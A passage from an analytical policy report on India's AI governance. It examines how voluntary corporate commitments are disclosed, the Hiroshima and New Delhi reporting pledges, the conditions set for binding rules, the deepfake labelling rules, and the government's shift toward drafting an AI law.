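These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. It may also have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The scoring could also be lenient. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

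Disclosure is the right thing to measure in India because the guidelines rely on the public, competitors and civil society to notice when a company falls short. In the United States, a university team reviewed hundreds of documents from 16 well-known companies and could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

 

Outside observers in India would have to monitor far more companies, most of them little known. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to particular kinds of company and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing. The Indian committee addressed all developers and deployers together and set no date for a first report.

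### The first Hiroshima reports

The White House commitments had no common set of questions for companies to answer. Under the Hiroshima framework, companies answer the same 39 questions, in seven sections, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Brookings review of the framework's first reporting cycle, is based on all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews.

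Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from India, although its membership of the Global Partnership on AI made Indian organisations eligible. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were too general to verify. Many organisations did not separate existing practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some leading developers, which had the staff to answer fully, referred readers to their own policy documents. The questions were part of the problem, because many covered only whether an organisation did something, and a company can truthfully answer yes after doing very little.

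The exercise helped organisations assign responsibilities and find gaps in their own policies, and business customers could learn something about a supplier. But a shared questionnaire did not make the answers reliable. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments count good reports in a company's favour when awarding contracts, an incentive that the Indian committee left out.

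### The New Delhi pledges

The companies that made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026 are supposed to report through the same framework. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They agreed that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish their data on how people use AI.

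In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, objected that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of these had reached the official outcome. His objection is hard to answer, because usage data will help economists study jobs and productivity but will not show whether a model is safe.

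The pledge on languages is more closely related to safety. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed it in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but described existing tests as weak. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of test questions, and a health test translated from English may omit questions Indian patients would ask about tuberculosis. They want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results. Without these, a company could add one Hindi test and truthfully say it had strengthened its evaluations.

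No progress report from a signatory appears to have attracted press coverage by early December 2026, though the companies still have until the Geneva summit to meet their commitment.

American pledges have moved towards outside checks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that the companies will set their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews. The accord is still voluntary. Four of its signatories had also signed pledges in New Delhi, but neither of those pledges included an external review.

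There is much less evidence on Indian companies. All 16 companies in the White House study had signed up to an American scheme, and none of the first 24 Hiroshima reports came from India. The Centre for Internet & Society's healthcare survey covers Indian organisations but predates the guidelines. The guidelines do not require companies to tell anyone which voluntary measures they have adopted, so the government has no routine way to count them.

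## The conditions for binding rules and the move towards an AI law

The drafting committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", but in several places it described circumstances in which binding rules might follow voluntary measures. Krishnan similarly said at the launch that "regulation is not the priority today", according to Aryan. By July 2026, he was promising to start drafting regulation.

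### The stated conditions

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* contain four conditions for binding rules, spread over different chapters.

| Condition | What would follow | What the committee left open |
|---|---|---|
| The industry "matures" | Regulators turn some voluntary measures into mandatory baseline requirements | Which measures, and how to recognise a mature industry |
| Voluntary measures produce evidence | The evidence supports binding rules | Who collects it, and how much is enough |
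| Existing regulations cannot tackle emerging risks to individuals | New rights or obligations, such as a right to move personal data between services | How many failures, or how serious, would show this |
| New risks and capabilities emerge | New laws, in the "long term" | Which capabilities, and how long the long term is |

None of the four has a threshold, a measure or a date. The committee could have told lenders what would happen if they did nothing, for instance by writing that the Reserve Bank would require transparency reports if fewer than half of large lenders had published one after a year.

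One argument for leaving the conditions loose is that AI changes quickly, so a threshold set in 2025 might be irrelevant by 2027. Another is that companies could do just enough to stay below a fixed threshold. The committee preferred flexible frameworks that regulators review periodically. But it also set no date for a review, so nobody has to check the conditions at any particular time.

The maturity condition also differs from the last two because it concerns the industry's capacity to bear regulation rather than danger to the public. The committee did not want to impose regulation at a "nascent stage". If a two-year-old start-up sold hospitals a faulty diagnostic tool, the maturity condition would favour waiting, but the danger would favour a rule. The committee does not explain which should prevail.

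The condition about existing law will be hard to test until the data protection act takes full effect. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, gives that date as 13 May 2027, 18 months after the guidelines. Until then, a privacy harm caused by AI may show only that the act is not yet fully in force.

The committee also advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", and then to choose the most useful and least burdensome instrument from a range between industry codes and binding rules. It advised them to avoid licences and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary", but the regulator itself decides what is necessary.

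MeitY has since shown that it can seek something close to prior approval without a licensing law. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not attract regulatory action and asked it to delay the Indian launch until the ministry finished consulting. Usernames are not AI, and the ministry's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, but the episode raised questions about whether officials were using platforms' legal immunity to approve products before launch, an approach similar to the one MeitY tried with AI models in March 2024.

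### Who would decide and enforce

The bodies that can already make binding rules would keep that power. MeitY can amend the rules under the Information Technology Act, sectoral regulators can write rules for their own fields, and only Parliament can pass a new law.

To coordinate these bodies, the drafting committee proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG), chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AIGG would study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need for legal amendments. The drafting committee did not give it the task of deciding when a condition for binding rules had been met, although its role would make it the obvious body to do so. All the suggested members were ministries, regulators or government advisory bodies. The expert committee would add engineers, lawyers and security specialists, but reserve no seat for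 consumer groups.

The government created its version in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which also has an expert committee. In a second column, from August, Nadkarni describes it as a high-level body that coordinates between ministries. Such a body could help when, for example, the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board both have a claim to regulate the same credit model. A coordinating role alone does not allow it to impose duties on companies.

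### The schedule for compliance

The committee came closest to setting a deadline in its chapter on accountability. After listing the six mechanisms for putting pressure on companies, it wrote that binding enforcement may be necessary later and that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" with the mechanisms "in the next 9-12 months". Nine to twelve months after publication is August to November 2026.

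The sentence could mean that MeitY had up to a year to publish a timetable, or that companies had up to a year to comply with one. Either way, the word "may" left the ministry free to do nothing, and a compliance schedule is odd for measures that the committee itself defined as optional.

It is unclear whether MeitY ever published the schedule. Nadkarni's August column, which describes the guidelines and the new institutions, does not mention it, but the period had only just begun. By then the ministry was talking publicly about a law.

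### Labels for AI-generated content

The first AI-specific measure to become binding was the labelling of synthetic content. MeitY published draft rules on 22 October 2025, two weeks before the guidelines. It issued the final version on 10 February 2026 as amendments to its 2021 rules for online platforms, and the new duties took effect on 20 February. They apply to audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event, but not to routine editing. The main duties are these:

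- Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that helps to trace it.
- Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, check the answer with technical tools, and display a label if it is.
- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, instead of the earlier 36 hours.

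A platform that neglects these duties risks losing its legal immunity. MeitY did soften the draft's requirement that a visible label cover at least a tenth of the image.

Visible harm best explains the move to binding rules. The drafting committee called deepfakes a "growing menace" and wanted "immediate action", but it recommended slower measures. It proposed a group of experts to develop global standards and a review by the AIGG that might lead to "additional legal measures if necessary". MeitY finished its rules two months before the government set up AIGEG.

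The draft rules came before the guidelines, so evidence from voluntary measures under the guidelines cannot have prompted them. One voluntary alternative was the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, which the committee cites. The standard attaches information about a file's origin to the file. MeitY could have waited to see how many Indian platforms adopted it, but deepfakes were already hurting people and a delay would have been hard to defend.

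The rules otherwise follow the committee's advice quite closely, since they address a present harm through a targeted change to existing regulations. Their technical weakness is that malicious actors can bypass tools for tracing content, as the committee warned, and a fraudster who runs a model on a private computer has no reason to add a label.

### The parliamentary committee

On 30 March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which includes MPs from both houses, urged the government to look into "a comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI. It also asked the government to explore age restrictions for certain platforms. The committee's report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), covers uses of AI from tax collection to weapons, and its advice on legislation takes up a single paragraph near the end.

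Their first reason was misuse, including financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, with particular concern for women and children. Their second was that several countries had already passed "stringent and binding laws". Misuse fits the guidelines' test of present harm, but foreign legislation is not among the drafting committee's conditions for binding rules. The committee had surveyed 13 jurisdictions, including the European Union and South Korea, without concluding that India should follow them.

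The MPs did not base their recommendation on how companies had performed under voluntary measures. Elsewhere in the report, they listed the New Delhi pledges among the results of the February summit and hoped the government would see the outcome implemented "both in letter and spirit".

Evidence from the agriculture ministry bears more directly on whether existing law is adequate. The ministry said that farmers hesitate to use AI partly because nobody knows who is liable if a system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop fails. This is a better argument for legislation than the general point about misuse, because fraud is already a crime, while a farmer whose crop fails might have to sue an app company, a model developer and a data supplier to find out which of them owes compensation.

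MeitY disagreed that a new law was needed, maintaining that the data protection rules and the three-hour removal rule were sufficient to protect users (Singh, *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*, 2026). The *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026) by PRS, an Indian legislative research group, records that the MPs also asked the government to speed up the draft amendments on AI content. The final amendments had already been in force for more than a month when the MPs adopted the report, so parts of it were probably out of date.

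The MPs also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, the planned replacement for the Information Technology Act. In a submission, the Home Ministry described that bill as a new legal framework for "emerging issues of AI". The government could therefore legislate on AI through a separate law or through the long-delayed bill.

### The ministry changes its position

The shift became public on 11 June 2026, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law for AI. Nadkarni reports that Vaishnaw called the world of AI "very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni thought the government might still include the new provisions in its revision of that Act.

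Vaishnaw's argument comes closest to the condition about existing law, but it did not rest on new findings. The drafting committee had already written in November 2025 that the Act was more than two decades old and needed an update. In particular, it wanted clearer rules on whether AI systems count as "intermediaries", online services that can claim immunity for other people's content. It thought many systems that generate content would not qualify.

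That question was still open in the summer, when the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots qualify and Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and the applicable provisions. The answer may be legally correct, but it leaves chatbot companies and people defamed by their chatbots with little idea of who would win in court.

Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच* (2026) reported on 3 July that Krishnan saw a need for additional steps and expected work on a new law to begin soon. The headline's link between the plan and AI's growing power was the outlet's framing. On 9 July, Krishnan said the ministry would consult different groups and begin drafting. Eight months after the guidelines were published, the government had reached a step that the committee had planned for the long term.

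Advances in AI had a clearer effect on the Reserve Bank. In early June it gave banks and other firms it regulates until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. A deputy governor confirmed that the bank had issued advisories and that regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, named after an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. On 24 June the bank also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that lenders buy from other companies.

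The Reserve Bank could act within weeks because it already had legal power over the banks. This supports the drafting committee's preference for sectoral regulators, at least in fields with a strong one.

### For and against a broad law

Nadkarni makes a moderate case for a central law, which could bring order to a growing collection of principles, sectoral requirements and court decisions as long as it did not slow innovation. She argues that the law would have to deal with the promotion of AI together with unanswered questions about responsibility, intermediary status, safety and redress. A law limited to those questions could establish whom the farmer could sue and whether the chatbot company has immunity. It would not need to require licences for models or classify every use of AI by risk.

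The main argument against a broad law is that courts and regulators are managing with the powers they have. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court stopped people from using AI tools to exploit the actor Allu Arjun's name, voice and image. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) cites this and similar rulings as a sign of judges' "growing comfort" with using existing law against AI harms. In July the same court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, finding at that preliminary stage that a copyright exception covered the storage of ANI's articles for training. The drafting committee had feared that the exception might be too narrow for this. A hastily written law could have settled the question badly for one side or the other.

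However, court orders are a poor substitute for routine protection. The people who won orders against deepfakes in 2026 included a film star, an MP and a Union minister. In the minister's case, on 5 August, the Bombay High Court asked why platforms had no effective process for removing clearly abusive material without a lawsuit.

Better figures on harm would help settle the argument. IBM's 2026 report on data breaches classified 26 per cent of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach at a record 255 million rupees. But IBM sells security products, and its figures concern attacks on organisations rather than harm from the AI systems those organisations deploy. The national incident database was supposed to fill that gap, but the committee had scheduled its launch only for the medium term.

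### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It was to cover safety, skills, inclusion and limits on harm, among other subjects, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper* (2026) adds psychological risks to the list. This is a wide range for one paper, and training workers requires quite different measures from stopping deepfakes.

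Vaishnaw put safety first and described deepfakes as a nuisance that could cause "huge problems in society", but he kept to the guidelines' approach. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for "a techno-legal solution", and gave industry primary responsibility for tackling the risks.

Vaishnaw's last point could mean two very different things. A law could make companies primarily responsible by requiring them to test their systems and pay for the damage they cause. Or the government could leave companies to manage the risks themselves, as the guidelines do, and legislate only for a few harms such as deepfakes.

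He was firmer on 23 October, when he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The drafting committee had rejected a separate law because of its "current assessment of risks", so a new assessment was a legitimate reason to change course. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell which risk had grown or by how much.

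On 28 October, Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Parliament's standing committee on information technology had chosen 17 subjects to review in 2026-27, including AI safety and deepfakes. The review will give MPs another chance to ask companies about their voluntary efforts, one of the six mechanisms in the guidelines.

Vaishnaw's one-month deadline for the consultation paper passed on 8 November without its release. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had cited these developments to explain the delay, and gave global concerns over AI and encryption as context. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

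Under the guidelines, new capabilities are a reason to adopt new laws, but MeitY cited them as a reason to postpone the first step towards one. A short delay is defensible if officials use it to deal with risks they had not considered in October. But advanced models will keep developing, so MeitY could give the same reason every month. A law would also take more time after the consultation paper. MeitY took ten months to turn the draft report of January 2025 into final guidelines, and those did not need a vote in Parliament.
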